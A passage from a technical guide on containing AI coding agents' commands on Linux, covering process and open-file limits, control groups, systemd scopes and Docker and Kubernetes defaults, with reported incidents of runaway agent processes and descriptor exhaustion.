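Root inside a user namespace is still subject to the process limit. It also cannot raise its hard limits, because that requires the capability in the machine's original namespace. When the machine's real root creates the namespace, the kernel sets no ceiling in the parent namespace, so a container service that runs as root needs to set a limit inside each container.

In 2022, the kernel developer Koutný, in *[RFC PATCH 0/6] RLIMIT_NPROC in ucounts fixups*, reported several early faults in the new counting, along with an older weakness. The kernel checks the count before a fork and increases it afterwards, so several processes that fork at the same moment can all pass the check. Koutný called the limit "rather advisory" for this reason. An overshoot of a few tasks hardly matters when the aim is to stop a fork bomb, but operators cannot rely on the exact number. Eric Biederman, who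 wrote the fixes that went into the kernel, found that the code for this limit had been inconsistent for twenty years.

### Failures that these limits suit

Per-process limits work well when a single process causes the trouble. `RLIMIT_CPU` will stop a test with an endless loop even if the harness has crashed, because the kernel counts the processor time. The test runs that outlived Cursor in the previous section were using a lot of processor time, so this limit could have ended them. A program that writes the same warning to its log forever produces one huge file, and `RLIMIT_FSIZE` stops that in the same way.

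A harness can apply both limits without administrator rights or a separate account:

`prlimit --cpu=600:610 --fsize=2147483648 --core=0 pytest -n 8`

These limits give each process ten minutes of processor time, plus ten more seconds to clean up if it catches the signal sent when the ten minutes run out. They also limit each file it writes to 2 GiB and turn off core dumps, which could otherwise fill the disk if hundreds of workers crashed. Most test suites would never reach these limits, but a job that trains a neural network or downloads a large model would need higher ones.

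The same line would not have helped with the 1,706 orphaned processes in the Antigravity report. Each was small and mostly idle, so it would have stayed far below every per-process limit.

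## Ceilings on open files

Linux limits open files with `RLIMIT_NOFILE`, which child processes inherit like other resource limits. An agent's commands can also hit ceilings for the account and for the whole machine. Some of these ceilings produce the same error message, and others produce a misleading one.

### What an open file costs

When a program opens a file, the kernel creates a record that includes the program's current position in the file. The kernel puts a pointer to the record in a free slot of the process's descriptor table and returns the slot's number, which is the file descriptor. The record takes up roughly 200 bytes and the slot takes up 8. While the file is open, the kernel also has to keep in memory the file's *inode*, the structure that describes the file on disk. The inode often takes up another kilobyte.

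Fork copies a process's descriptor table but not the open-file records that the table points to. If a harness with 200 open files starts ten children and none of them closes anything, the eleven processes hold 2,200 descriptors but share 200 records. The per-process limit applies to slots in the table, while the machine-wide ceiling applies to records.

Descriptors now refer to much more than files. Poettering (2021), in *File Descriptor Limits*, lists devices, timers, blocks of memory and processes, and writes that programs often have a few thousand descriptors open. Some descriptors use far more memory than one for a plain file. A pipe, for example, can hold 64 KiB of unread data.

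### The ceilings and their errors

| Ceiling | What it limits | Error | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `RLIMIT_NOFILE` | Descriptors of one process | `EMFILE`, "Too many open files" | Soft 1,024. Hard 4,096 from the kernel, 524,288 under systemd |
| `fs.nr_open` | The value to which anyone can raise `RLIMIT_NOFILE` | `EPERM`, "Operation not permitted" | 1,048,576 from the kernel, often 1,073,741,816 under systemd |
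| `fs.file-max` | Open-file records on the whole machine | `ENFILE`, "Too many open files in system" | About one per 10 KB of memory from the kernel, practically unlimited under systemd |
| `fs.inotify.max_user_watches` | Files and directories that one account's programs watch for changes | `ENOSPC`, "No space left on device" | 8,192 to 1,048,576, depending on memory |
| `fs.inotify.max_user_instances` | Separate watch lists of one account | `EMFILE`, "Too many open files" | 128 |
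| `fs.epoll.max_user_watches` | Descriptors that one account's programs monitor for incoming data | `ENOSPC`, "No space left on device" | 4% of low memory, at about 160 bytes per watch |

The epoll figure comes from the Linux kernel's *Documentation for /proc/sys/fs/*. On a machine with 64 GiB of memory, it allows about 17 million watches, which few agents will reach. The kernel logs a message when the machine reaches `fs.file-max`, so an operator can confirm that cause afterwards.

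According to ManKier's *proc_sys_fs*, a process with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` can keep opening files past the machine-wide setting `fs.file-max`, but the other machine-wide setting, `fs.nr_open`, limits privileged processes too. Root can still change either setting unless a container prevents it.

Of these ceilings, a coding agent is most likely to hit the inotify ones unexpectedly. Editors and development servers use inotify to detect changed files, and each watch covers one directory but not its subdirectories. A JavaScript project with its dependencies can easily have 20,000 directories. If an agent starts a development server in each of five copies of such a project, the servers need 100,000 watches, which count towards the same total as those of the developer's editor.

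The resulting message, "No space left on device", wrongly suggests that the disk is full. A model that takes it literally may start deleting files to make room. A program that reaches the limit on watch lists can get "Too many open files" with only a dozen descriptors open, and raising `ulimit -n` won't help.

### Servers and harnesses that run out

A server needs a new descriptor for each connection it accepts. When it reaches its limit on open descriptors, the call that accepts connections fails with `EMFILE`, but clients already connected still get replies, so the server can look healthy. A new client often connects successfully and then gets no reply, because the kernel completes the connection and queues it until the server accepts it. Some servers also begin to use a whole processor, because the kernel keeps reporting that a connection is waiting and the server keeps trying to accept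 it.

HiveMQ's *Systemd <=240 version defaults Max open files to 65535*, a support page for a message broker, warns that the server may also be unable to write its logs. If so, there may be no record of what caused the failure.

A harness can run out of descriptors in much the same way. To run a command and capture its output, it typically creates three pipes, for input, output and errors. Each pipe has two ends, so this takes six descriptors. The harness closes three of them once the child process has its copies. If a bug keeps the other three open after the command ends, a harness that starts with 60 open descriptors and a limit of 1,024 fails after about 320 commands, and a coding agent can make that many tool calls in one turn.

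After that, the harness can't create the pipes, so it never forks. The model gets "Too many open files" for every command it tries, including `ls` and any command that would find the leak. The model can't fix this with `ulimit -n 4096`, because the harness can't start a shell to run it. Somebody has to restart the harness or raise its limit from outside.

### Reports from Macs

macOS normally starts programs with a soft limit of 256, so the same leak would stop the harness after about 65 commands. Watching files is also more expensive there. One of the system's two main methods needs an open descriptor for every file or directory it watches, so watches use up the ordinary limit.

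*OpenClaw Gateway File Descriptor Exhaustion Fix*, by thomas-jian-zhang, seems to describe a case of this. OpenClaw's central process, the gateway, watches every file in the agent's workspace. When someone puts a Python environment or a large dataset there, the gateway runs out of descriptors. It keeps running but stops responding, and attempts to run commands fail with "spawn EBADF", which means "bad file descriptor" and does not indicate that a limit was reached. The page offers a repair tool and gives no measurements, so it is weak evidence of the mechanism.

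A better-documented failure affected a process that did not belong to the agent. On OpenAI's forum, lyf-fk (2026) describes Macs on which Codex's desktop application disabled a system service, and a reply quotes an earlier, more detailed bug report. According to that report, the application tried to start its own main program more than ten times a second, without any prompt from the user. macOS passed each attempt to `syspolicyd`, the service that checks whether programs are safe to run, and then refused it. Within minutes, `syspolicyd` reached its soft limit of 256 descriptors and could not check anything, so no application on the machine would start. Apple's calculator, for example, failed the check with "Too many open files".

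In three trials, quitting Codex stopped the attempts immediately, and reopening it restarted them. A limit on Codex's own descriptors would not have helped, because the service, `syspolicyd`, held the descriptors. Raising the service's limit helped only partly. After lyf-fk raised the Mac's limit to 65,536, `syspolicyd` held about 2,540 descriptors for the Codex program and still used 120% to 250% of a processor.

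The largest reported case is *[macOS] agent-exec opens 100k+ vnode FDs while scanning nested worktrees*, from Cursor's forum. The user's project contained 1,802 directories that another coding tool had created for copies of the repository. About 1,500 were stale or partial, but some of the complete copies held about 8,000 files each. When the user opened the project, the process that runs Cursor's agent commands went from 1,826 descriptors to 106,139 in about sixteen seconds. The whole machine had 117,226 open files by then. Cursor reported that the system's file table had overflowed, and it could not start `ps`, which lists processes. macOS restarted after its first process, launchd, exited.

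Cursor's staff confirmed that the scan for ignore files did not limit how many files it opened at once. They also agreed with the user that raising `ulimit -n` would not help, since the machine-wide table was full. A lower limit probably would have helped. With a limit of 10,000 descriptors, the scan would have failed with `EMFILE` while the machine-wide table still had room. The low macOS default gave no protection. The process reached 106,139 descriptors, so its soft limit must have been raised, as many programs do for themselves at startup.

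### A bound for the whole tree

Control groups have no controller for file descriptors, so an operator who wants to limit a process tree's total has to limit both the number of tasks and the number of descriptors per process. If a control group allows 100 tasks and each process may have 1,024 descriptors, the tree can have at most 100 × 1,024 = 102,400 descriptors.

The number is usually far lower. Threads of one process normally share a descriptor table, so 100 tasks may have only ten tables, or 10,240 descriptors. Most processes also use a few dozen descriptors rather than a thousand. Many descriptors inherited through fork point to the same records, so the kernel has fewer open files than there are descriptors.

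The calculation is valid only if 1,024 is the *hard* value. With systemd's default hard value of 524,288, the bound becomes 52,428,800. The product also limits descriptors, not open files. A program can map a file into its memory and close the descriptor, which frees the slot but leaves the file's record in the kernel. Linux allows about 65,000 mappings per process by default, so a hostile program could keep many more files open than the product allows.

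The documentation of Scarab, a runtime for AI agents, confuses two of these quantities. Scarab's *cgroups* lists "pids.max + rlimit" as the control for a setting called `max_open_files`. `pids.max` limits the number of tasks, and a single-threaded process that opens a thousand files still counts as one task. With the example value of 64, an agent that starts 65 threads would fail with "Resource temporarily unavailable" even if it had few files open. The rlimit does restrict open files, but separately for each process. If the runtime writes 64 to both, the process tree can have up to 64 × 64 = 4,096 descriptors, even though the user asked for a maximum of 64 open files.

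Rivet's *Resource Limits* describes agentOS, a runtime that avoids the confusion. It gives each agent a simulated machine with separate caps on processes, descriptors and sockets, and exceeding each one produces its own error. The descriptor cap covers the whole simulated machine, so it directly limits the total number of open descriptors. An ordinary virtual machine can do the same with its own `fs.file-max` if the agent lacks administrator rights inside it.

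### What the memory controller covers

The memory controller indirectly limits most of the memory that open files use. Poettering explains that the kernel charges for descriptors as it does for other small pieces of memory. Current kernels also charge for open-file records, descriptor tables, both kinds of watch, data waiting in pipes and the buffers of network connections. If another control group has already loaded a file's inode, the inode stays charged to that group.

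The records for 102,400 plain files take up about 20 MB, or somewhat over 100 MB with their inodes. If the descriptors all belong to pipes, the 51,200 pipes could hold 3.1 GiB of unread data at 64 KiB each. Linux reduces this total to about 456 MiB with an allowance for each account. According to the Linux kernel documentation, once an unprivileged user has 1,024 pipes of the default size, each new pipe gets only two pages, normally 8 KiB. The developer's other programs also get these smaller pipes until the account's use falls.

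However, a memory limit does not protect the machine-wide file table. On an 8 GiB machine without systemd, `fs.file-max` is about 800,000. An agent can fill the table by opening one file 800,000 times across a few processes with high open-file limits. The records take up only about 160 MB, well below a memory limit of 1 GiB. Under systemd, the table has practically no ceiling, and memory runs out first.

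### MySQL and the billion-file limit

A very high limit can cause an outage even if no program opens many files. Containerd, the program that starts containers for Docker and many Kubernetes clusters, had `LimitNOFILE=infinity` in its systemd service file from 2020 to 2023. In an issue that zlangbert opened, a maintainer explains that containers inherited the limit from containerd and that Kubernetes clusters could not override it for a single container.

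Linux has no infinite value for the open-file limit, so systemd must convert "infinity" to a number. Older versions of systemd used 65,535, according to HiveMQ. Newer versions use the maximum set by `fs.nr_open`, which is about a billion where systemd raises that setting at boot and about a million where it does not. Patrakov (2019) reports a limit of 1,073,741,816 in *mysqld eats more than 16 GB of memory on startup*.

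The database server MySQL 5.7 keeps a table of its open files, and Oracle's source code shows how the table became so large. At startup, if the limit on open files is higher than the number the server needs, the server allocates one table entry for every descriptor the limit allows. The code treats an infinite limit as a special case, but not a limit of a billion. The server then fills the new entries with zeros, so the whole table takes up physical memory and not just address space.

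A kernel log in the forum post *Mysql:5.7 docker image breaks the system* fits this explanation. The MySQL server had 16,859,328 kB of virtual memory when the OOM killer terminated it. At 16 bytes per entry, the table would take 16,777,216 kB of that, leaving about 80 MB for everything else. With a limit of 1,048,576, the same table would take only 16 MiB. The log also records the shortage as machine-wide, so the container had not reached a memory limit of its own.

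l3s2d (2023), in *[containerd] certain containers consume all available memory*, gives a single command that reproduces the fault, `docker run -i mysql:5.7`, and warns that it may freeze the computer. A coding agent that needs a test database could easily run that command. MySQL's packages for some Linux systems include a service file that sets the open-file limit to 5,000, but a container starts the server without using that file.

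Docker's developers had chosen infinity for speed. Sarai argues in *contrib*, a change to Docker's service file, that setting limits there slowed every container because all of them inherited the limits. Containerd's developers switched between infinity and 1,048,576 several times, then removed the setting in 2023. Containers now get systemd's default limits of 1,024 (soft) and 524,288 (hard). The maintainer in the issue says later versions of MySQL also appear to have fixed the oversized table.

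The new default could be too low. *containerd / kubernetes / open file limits*, from the Dutch hosting company OSSO, describes an upgrade after which the message broker VerneMQ would not start properly. It was now limited to 1,024 descriptors and could not open one of its own code files. On a few servers that still had the old limit, a VerneMQ broker had the most descriptors open, at 16,831, and the next process had 3,064. OSSO settled on a soft limit of 131,072, which leaves ample room for these programs, and a descriptor leak still shows up earlier than it would at half a million.

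OSSO also writes that containerd's earlier changes had no practical effect. That was true on OSSO's Ubuntu servers, because Debian and Ubuntu had left out systemd's change to `fs.nr_open`. On Arch Linux, which kept systemd's change, containerd's changes altered the open-file limit by a factor of a thousand.

High limits also slow down programs that close every possible descriptor before starting another program, so that the new program does not inherit files it should not have. If each call takes a tenth of a microsecond, closing a million descriptors takes a tenth of a second, but closing a billion takes almost two minutes. A harness written this way would add that delay to every command. Since version 5.9, Linux has had a call, `close_range`, that closes a range of descriptors at once. Boccassi (2024), in *File descriptor hard limit is now bumped to the kernel max*, announced that Debian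 would adopt the limit of a billion after all, even though this would break programs that still close descriptors one at a time. A reply on the same mailing list, *Re* (2024), reports that JetBrains' programming environments had trouble with the change.

### Why the soft value stays at 1,024

Systemd keeps the soft value low because of `select`, an old system call that lets a program wait for several descriptors at once. A program passes it a fixed-size table with room for descriptors 0 to 1,023. If a program adds descriptor 1,500, it can write past the end of the table and corrupt its own memory. The kernel normally assigns the lowest free number to a new descriptor, so with a limit of 1,024, every number fits.

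The hard limit is high so that programs that don't use `select` can raise their own soft limit at startup. McVittie made this change for D-Bus, the service through which Linux desktop programs exchange messages. Poettering recommends the same for any modern program that needs many descriptors, but says it should set the soft limit back to 1,024 for the programs it starts.

This advice applies to a harness, which may need several thousand descriptors for its sessions and tool servers, while a command that the model chooses may still use `select`. The harness can raise its own soft limit and then restore the child's to 1,024 between fork and exec.

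## Limits on a group of processes

Control groups can limit the total resources a process tree uses, which most per-process limits cannot do. They were added to Linux in 2008, based on work by engineers at Google. The redesigned version 2 became official with Linux 4.5 in 2016, and most current distributions use it.

### The hierarchy

Control groups appear as directories, usually under `/sys/fs/cgroup`. Making a directory creates a group, and a directory inside it is a child group. The files in each directory show what the group uses and set its limits. Writing a process's ID to `cgroup.procs` moves the process into the group. Children it forks afterwards start in the same group, so a harness only has to move the shell.

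The harness should move a command into its group before the command has used much memory. Heo explains that memory stays charged to the group in which a process first used it. If a tool server has loaded 2 GiB before the harness moves it, the new group's count leaves out those 2 GiB. The harness can move the child between fork and exec, or create it directly in the chosen group with `CLONE_INTO_CGROUP`, an option of a newer system call.

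A new group has no limit files until its parent enables the controllers, each of which handles one resource. The parent does this through its `cgroup.subtree_control` file, which starts out empty. A group can only enable a controller that its own parent has enabled for it. If `memory.max` is missing from a group's directory, the usual reason is that a group above it has not enabled the memory controller. Apart from the root, a group that divides memory or disk traffic among its children cannot hold processes of its own. To limit its commands separately, a harness therefore needs one child group for itself and another for the commands.

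These commands, run as root, create the group used as an example below:

```
cd /sys/fs/cgroup
echo "+pids +memory +cpu +io" > cgroup.subtree_control
mkdir agent
echo 200 > agent/pids.max
echo 4294967296 > agent/memory.max
echo "200000 100000" > agent/cpu.max
```

These limits allow the group 200 tasks, 4 GiB of memory and two processors' worth of CPU time. On most machines systemd manages the top of the control group hierarchy, so a harness would normally create the group through systemd.

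A parent group's limit applies to the combined use of all its descendants. When a process uses another page of memory, the kernel counts the page against the process's own group and every group above it, any of which may have a limit. Suppose a group called `agents` has a limit of 8 GiB and contains three sessions with limits of 4 GiB each. Linux accepts this, although the three limits add up to 12 GiB. One busy session can use its full 4 GiB, but if two sessions use 3.5 GiB each, only 1 GiB remains for the third, even though its own limit is 4 GiB.

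An agent with permission to create groups inside its own can therefore divide its allowance but not increase it. By default, it can create any number of groups, but setting `cgroup.max.descendants` limits the number.

### Tasks

`pids.max` caps the number of tasks in a group and the groups below it. Threads count as tasks, so the eight workers from the first section, with sixteen threads each, use 128 of the 200 allowed. At the limit, any attempt to start a process or thread fails with "Resource temporarily unavailable", while existing tasks keep running. Bash retries a failed fork after one, two, four and eight seconds, so a command can seem to hang for fifteen seconds before the model receives the error. A Python program that cannot start a thread reports "can't start new thread", without mentioning a limit.

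Unlike the account-wide `RLIMIT_NPROC`, `pids.max` doesn't count the developer's browser and editor, and it applies to root. According to Heo, no fork can take a group past the limit. A group can still exceed it if somebody lowers the limit or moves more processes in, and then the group can't start new tasks until the count falls below the limit.

Zombies count too, but `cgroup.procs` does not list them. The group's task count, `pids.current`, may therefore be 200 when the list shows only a dozen processes. Threads can cause the same discrepancy, since the list shows each process once.

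### Memory

The memory controller counts physical memory, not reserved address space. When a parent and its children share a page after a fork, the kernel counts the page once. The total includes cached file data as well as the kernel memory used for open files and connections, which the previous section covered.

Because cached data counts towards the limit, a group can be close to its limit without being short of memory. A search through a 10 GiB repository may fill a group limited to 4 GiB with cached files, which the kernel drops when a program needs the space. The kernel can't drop files in *tmpfs*, a file system that keeps its contents in memory and that many distributions use for `/tmp`. If an agent downloads a 3 GiB dataset there, the memory stays in use after the download command exits. Unless the kernel can move some of the data to swap, later commands have only 1 GiB until somebody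 deletes the file.

When a group reaches `memory.max`, the kernel first tries to reclaim memory from it. If that fails, the OOM killer kills a process inside the group, never one outside it, so the 16 GB database in the first section's example would survive a shortage caused by the agent's limit. The program that needed the memory usually gets no error. Heo explains that ordinary small allocations succeed unless the OOM killer picks the process making the request. The model receives the word "Killed" or output that ends abruptly, which is less informative than the "Cannot allocate memory" error that an address-space limit produces.

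Killing one process can leave the others in a bad state. If the OOM killer kills one of eight test workers, the test runner may start a replacement, which fills the same memory again. Setting `memory.oom.group` to 1 makes the kernel kill the whole group instead. This setting is off by default. A harness in the same group would also be killed, unless it was exempt from the OOM killer.

`memory.high` is a gentler limit. Above it, the kernel slows the group's processes and makes them reclaim memory, but does not call the OOM killer, and usage can keep rising. Heo recommends it where a program outside the group monitors it and can grant more memory or end the job. The manual for systemd, which calls the setting `MemoryHigh`, recommends it as the main control, with `MemoryMax` as "the last line of defense". Without a monitor or a hard limit, a job that needs more memory may run extremely slowly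 for hours, and the model may receive only a timeout error.

Swap has a separate limit, `memory.swap.max`. If the machine has 32 GiB of free swap and nobody sets this limit, a group limited to 4 GiB of memory can hold about 36 GiB before the OOM killer acts. The swapping also slows the disk for processes outside the group. Setting the swap limit to 0 prevents this slowdown, but the OOM killer then acts sooner.

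An operator can also protect other programs instead of restricting the agent. `memory.low` reserves memory for a group on a best-effort basis, so the kernel takes memory from unprotected groups first. For example, giving the developer's editor 3 GiB of this protection keeps it responsive while letting the agent use any free memory.

### Processor time

The file `cpu.max` contains a quota and a period, both in microseconds. The example's "200000 100000" allows the group 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds of elapsed time, which is equivalent to two processors running constantly.

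On a machine with eight processors, eight busy threads use up the 200 milliseconds of processor time in 25 milliseconds. The kernel then stops them all for the remaining 75 milliseconds. A build that needs 80 seconds of processor time, spread evenly over eight threads, takes 40 seconds instead of 10. No program gets an error, but tests that depend on timing may fail, and the harness may reach its timeout.

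With two busy threads, the same group would hardly ever have to stop, and the build would still take 40 seconds but need less memory, since it would have fewer workers. But many programs set their number of workers by counting the machine's processors, without checking the quota. The *cpuset* controller handles this better because it restricts a group to particular processors, and programs that check which processors they may use get the smaller number.

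`cpu.weight` sets a group's share of processor time instead of a ceiling. Weights run from 1 to 10,000, with a default of 100, and are compared only among groups with the same parent. If the agent's group has weight 20 and the developer's programs have weight 100, the agent gets 20/120, or one sixth, of the processor time when both could use all of it. On eight processors, that is about 1.3 processors. When the developer's programs are idle, the agent can use all eight.

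A weight suits a laptop, where unused processor time is wasted. A quota is more useful to a company that hosts agents for several customers, because each customer's performance then depends less on what the others do. Operators can set both.

Neither file restricts processes that use Linux's real-time scheduling, which normally requires extra privileges. The container software Docker lets an operator grant these privileges with the option `--cap-add=sys_nice`, according to Docker's *Resource constraints*. An agent's container should not have this option, because it could let a command run outside its processor quota.

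### Disk traffic

`io.max` limits how many bytes or how many operations per second a group may read from or write to one disk. For example, this line limits writes to 100 MiB per second on the disk that the kernel numbers 8:16:

`echo "8:16 wbps=104857600" > agent/io.max`

A program that exceeds a read limit waits longer for its data. Writes behave less predictably, because a program normally writes into memory and the kernel copies the data to disk later. A large write may therefore start at full speed and stall once too much data is waiting to be copied to disk.

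The kernel must identify which group caused those delayed writes. Heo lists ext2, ext4, btrfs, f2fs and xfs as the file systems on which it can do this. On other file systems, it attributes the writes to the root group, which has no limits. The kernel also assigns each file's delayed writes to a single group, so it may attribute some to the wrong group if two agents in different groups write to the same log.

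`io.max` limits how fast a group of processes can read and write, not how much disk space it can use. At 100 MiB per second, the AI Scientist's checkpoints would have taken about two and a half hours to write. The limit would have kept the disk responsive and given somebody time to notice, but the disk would still have filled up.

`io.latency` can also protect the developer's programs from a busy agent by setting a target for how long their group's disk requests should take. If the group misses the target, the kernel limits neighbouring groups with looser targets, if necessary to one request at a time each.

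### A fork bomb in the example group

Suppose the agent runs a small compiled program that does nothing but fork in an endless loop. It starts as the only process in the example group, on a machine with eight processors and 64 GiB of memory. The number of copies doubles each round, reaching 128 after seven rounds. During the eighth round it reaches the group's limit of 200, and every further fork fails.

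After the task limit stops the program from growing, its 200 copies keep trying to fork, and each failed attempt uses processor time. If the processor controller is not enabled, each copy competes equally with every other thread for the machine's eight processors. An editor with one busy thread would then get 8/201, or about 4%, of a processor. (Linux can also divide processor time between sessions automatically, which may help the editor.) Enabling the controller helps even without a quota, because the 200 copies then compete as one group. With default weights and one other busy group, the copies would together get four of the eight processors.

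The quota of two processors gives each copy about 1% of a processor and leaves the other six free for the developer's programs, so most users would probably notice only the fan noise.

If each copy uses 1 MiB, the group does not reach its 4 GiB memory limit, since 200 copies need only 200 MiB. Heo gives this as a reason for a separate task controller. If each copy uses 50 MiB, the 82nd takes the group over the memory limit, well before it has 200 tasks. The OOM killer then kills one copy, which frees enough memory for another to fork, and this can repeat indefinitely. Setting `memory.oom.group` normally breaks the cycle by making the OOM killer kill every copy.

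Disk limits matter only if the copies write something. If they append error messages to a log and the group has a write limit of 20 MiB per second, the log can grow by about 70 GiB an hour. Other programs can still use the disk until it is full.

While the bomb runs, any command the harness starts in the agent's group fails, even `ls`. A harness outside the group can end the bomb by writing to `cgroup.kill`. This works without a free task slot because it doesn't start another process.

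### Slow leaks and sudden bursts

Suppose a development server starts at 1 GiB and leaks 100 MiB a minute, in a group with `memory.high` at 3 GiB and `memory.max` at 4 GiB. After about twenty minutes it reaches `memory.high` and the kernel starts to throttle it. Even if throttling didn't slow the leak, the server would take another ten minutes to reach `memory.max`, so a monitor that checks once a minute has plenty of time to restart it. Throttling alone would not help much, because the server keeps its leaked memory and would eventually have to be stopped anyway.

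A linker, which combines compiled files into one program, might need 3.5 GiB for five seconds and then exit. With the same settings, the link takes longer but will probably succeed. If the hard limit were 3 GiB, the kernel would kill the linker a few seconds before it finished, and the model might run the same build again with the same result. But a burst that needs 5 GiB can reach the hard limit between the checks of a monitor that runs once a minute, so the kernel has to act by itself.

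The same applies to tasks. The orphaned processes in the Antigravity report accumulated at roughly 155 a day. On Linux, a limit of 500 tasks would have stopped that growth within about three days, and an hourly check would have caught it too. A fork bomb grows too fast for such a check to catch. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, has a feature called *eviction* that stops containers when a machine runs low on process IDs. Its documentation page *Process ID Limits And Reservations* warns that Kubernetes measures the number of free IDs only periodically, so a fast-growing program can exhaust them between two measurements. The page recommends setting a hard limit as well.

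### Counters and pressure readings

Each group keeps counters that help an operator tell which limit a program reached.

| Limit | What a program experiences | What rises |
|---|---|---|
| `pids.max` | It cannot start a process or thread | `max` in `pids.events` |
| `memory.high` | It runs slowly | `high` in `memory.events` |
| `memory.max` | It slows down, and the kernel may kill it | `max` in `memory.events`, then `oom` and `oom_kill` if reclaim fails |
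| `memory.swap.max` | Nothing directly, but the group runs out of memory sooner | `max` in `memory.swap.events` |
| `cpu.max` | It stops for part of each period | `nr_throttled` and `throttled_usec` in `cpu.stat` |
| `io.max` | Its reads and writes take longer | No counter of its own, but usually `io.pressure` |

These counters help identify which of the four limits in the first section made a fork fail, since all four can produce the same message. A harness can read `pids.events` before and after a command. If the count has risen, the group reached its limit, and the harness can prompt the model to use fewer workers. If it hasn't, something else caused the failure, perhaps a parent group's limit or the account's.

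The memory counters can also help distinguish kills caused by a limit in the group or one below it from kills caused by a shortage elsewhere. `oom_kill` rises whenever an OOM killer ends one of the group's processes, whatever the reason, while `oom` rises when the group or one below it reaches its memory limit. If only `oom_kill` has risen, the shortage was probably in a parent group or on the whole machine. A harness has to read the counters before anyone removes the group, because the files disappear with it.

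Most of these counters show that a program reached a limit but not how much time it lost. Memory use is also a poor guide to lost time. Heo gives the example of a program that saves network data to a file, which can fill all available memory with cached data but might run just as well with very little. *PSI* (Weiner, 2018) describes *pressure stall information*, which measures the lost time. The kernel records the share of time that tasks had to wait for the processor, memory or disk traffic.

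Each reading has two lines. "Some" is the share of time in which at least one task was waiting, and "full" is the share in which every task with work to do was waiting. Suppose a group has two tasks with work to do during a ten-second period. One waits three seconds for memory, and the other waits during two of those seconds. "Some" is 30% and "full" is 20%. A high "full" value for memory means the group spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory and makes little progress.

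The kernel averages both values over 10, 60 and 300 seconds. A leak that has reached the throttle raises all three averages, while a short burst mainly raises the 10-second one. The fork bomb in the example would produce very high processor pressure and almost no memory pressure. Tasks have no pressure file, so an operator has to check `pids.events` to see why new commands fail.

A harness can have the kernel notify it instead of repeatedly reading these files. Writing "some 150000 1000000" to a group's `memory.pressure` requests a notification when tasks have waited for memory for at least 150 milliseconds within one second. The window can be between half a second and ten seconds, but a program without administrator rights must choose a multiple of two seconds. The notification comes soon enough to catch most leaks, but a fork bomb could fill its group before it arrives.

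### What the platforms set by default

The kernel's own default for all these limits is "max", which means no limit. Docker, Kubernetes and systemd mostly leave it that way.

By default, a Docker container may use as much processor time and memory as the host allows. An operator has to ask for the limits in the example:

`docker run --pids-limit=200 --memory=4g --memory-swap=4g --cpus=2 my-agent`

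`--memory-swap` sets the total of memory and swap, so giving it the same value as `--memory` turns swap off. If the operator leaves it out, the container gets as much swap as memory, so a 4 GiB memory limit allows 8 GiB in total if the host has enough swap. Docker warns that `free` inside the container reports the host's swap, not the container's, so a model that uses it to check available swap will get the wrong figure.

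Kubernetes runs containers in *pods*, groups of one or more containers on the same machine. A pod has no memory or processor limit unless its author sets one or the cluster's administrator configures a default. The administrator instead sets a single per-pod task limit for all the pods on a machine. Kubernetes's suggested limit, for example, is 1,000 process IDs per pod on a machine with 262,144 IDs and fewer than 250 pods.

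The default value is −1, which lets a pod use all the IDs that the machine has available for pods, according to *KEP-757*, Kubernetes' original design for this feature. Broadcom's *PodPidsLimit Configuration and Recommended Values in VKS* calls this "unlimited" and recommends that customers of its Kubernetes product keep the default, since Broadcom does not test other values. By contrast, Red Hat's OpenShift service on AWS, a commercial version of Kubernetes, has allowed 4,096 IDs per pod since version 4.11, up from 1,024 in earlier versions.

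Kubernetes' developers are working on a separate task limit for each pod, partly because of AI agents. *KEP-6063* describes an operator who runs agents alongside trusted applications and currently has to lower the limit for everything on the machine to contain the agents. Under the proposal, the machine could keep a limit of 4,096 while each agent's pod had a limit of 2,048. The lower limit would apply, so a pod's author could not exceed the administrator's limit. A pod's limit could be any value from 128 to 16,384. The developers plan to introduce the feature in Kubernetes 1.38, switched off at first.

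By default, systemd limits tasks but not memory, processor time or disk traffic. The standard rule, shown in a distribution's patch that changes it (*pid1 bump DefaultTasksMax to 80 of the kernel pid.ma.patch*), allows each service or scope 15% of the smallest of three machine-wide limits: the highest process ID, the total number of threads and the root group's own task limit. Systemd raises the highest process ID to 4,194,304, so the thread limit is usually the smallest. On a machine with 64 GiB of memory, the kernel allows roughly 500,000 threads, so each service or scope may have about 75,000 tasks.

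A limit of 75,000 keeps one service from taking every task slot, but it gives little protection against a fork bomb. The bomb's 75,000 spinning processes would still make the machine nearly unusable unless something also limited their processor time. CentOS's *pid1* (2020) raised the share to 80%, or about 400,000 tasks on the same machine, with the comment that this should be enough "even for the very big deployments". To limit an agent to 200 tasks, an operator has to set `TasksMax=200` explicitly.

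## Where to draw the boundary around an agent's commands

Anyone who limits an agent with control groups has to decide which processes share a group. If the group is too wide, a runaway command can bring down the harness as well. If it is too narrow, it leaves out programs that the agent starts indirectly, such as linters.

### Services, scopes and slices

On most Linux machines, programs normally get a control group by asking systemd for one. A *service* holds processes that systemd starts itself, in a clean environment and with systemd as their parent. A *scope* holds processes that another program started. According to Debian's *systemd.scope*, a scope has no main process and lasts until its last process exits. A *slice* holds services, scopes and other slices but no processes of its own, and a limit on a slice covers everything inside it.

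A scope is usually the easiest choice for a harness, because pipes, the working directory and exit statuses work as they would without one. According to *systemd-run(1)*, the command also inherits the harness's environment variables, including any API keys stored in them. A service would not inherit these variables, but the harness would have to pass on input and output explicitly.

Stopping a scope ends every process in it, including background servers that have called `setsid`. `RuntimeMaxSec` stops the scope after a fixed time, which would have ended the scripts that Ash left running, but there is no time limit by default. A scope created by an ordinary user normally ends when the user logs out of their last session, unless they have run `loginctl enable-linger`. An agent that works overnight on a remote server may need this option, and it can also turn the option on itself, since users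 normally need no permission to do so.

### Starting a command in a scope

This command runs a project's tests in a scope with limits on memory, swap, tasks and processor time:

```
systemd-run --user --scope --unit=agent-tests \
  --slice=agent-jobs.slice --expand-environment=no \
  -p MemoryHigh=6G -p MemoryMax=8G -p MemorySwapMax=1G \
  -p TasksMax=300 -p CPUQuota=400% -p OOMPolicy=kill \
  prlimit --nofile=1024:4096 pytest -n 8
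```

`--user` sends the request to the user's own copy of systemd, which runs without administrator rights. The scope is named `agent-tests.scope` and goes into the `agent-jobs.slice` slice. A harness that runs several commands at once can leave out `--unit`, and `systemd-run` will generate a different name for each.

The kernel throttles the tests when they use more than 6 GiB of memory and calls the OOM killer if it can't keep them within 8 GiB. They can also use up to 1 GiB of swap and four processors' worth of processor time, and run up to 300 tasks. `OOMPolicy`, explained later in this section, determines what happens to the other processes after a kill.

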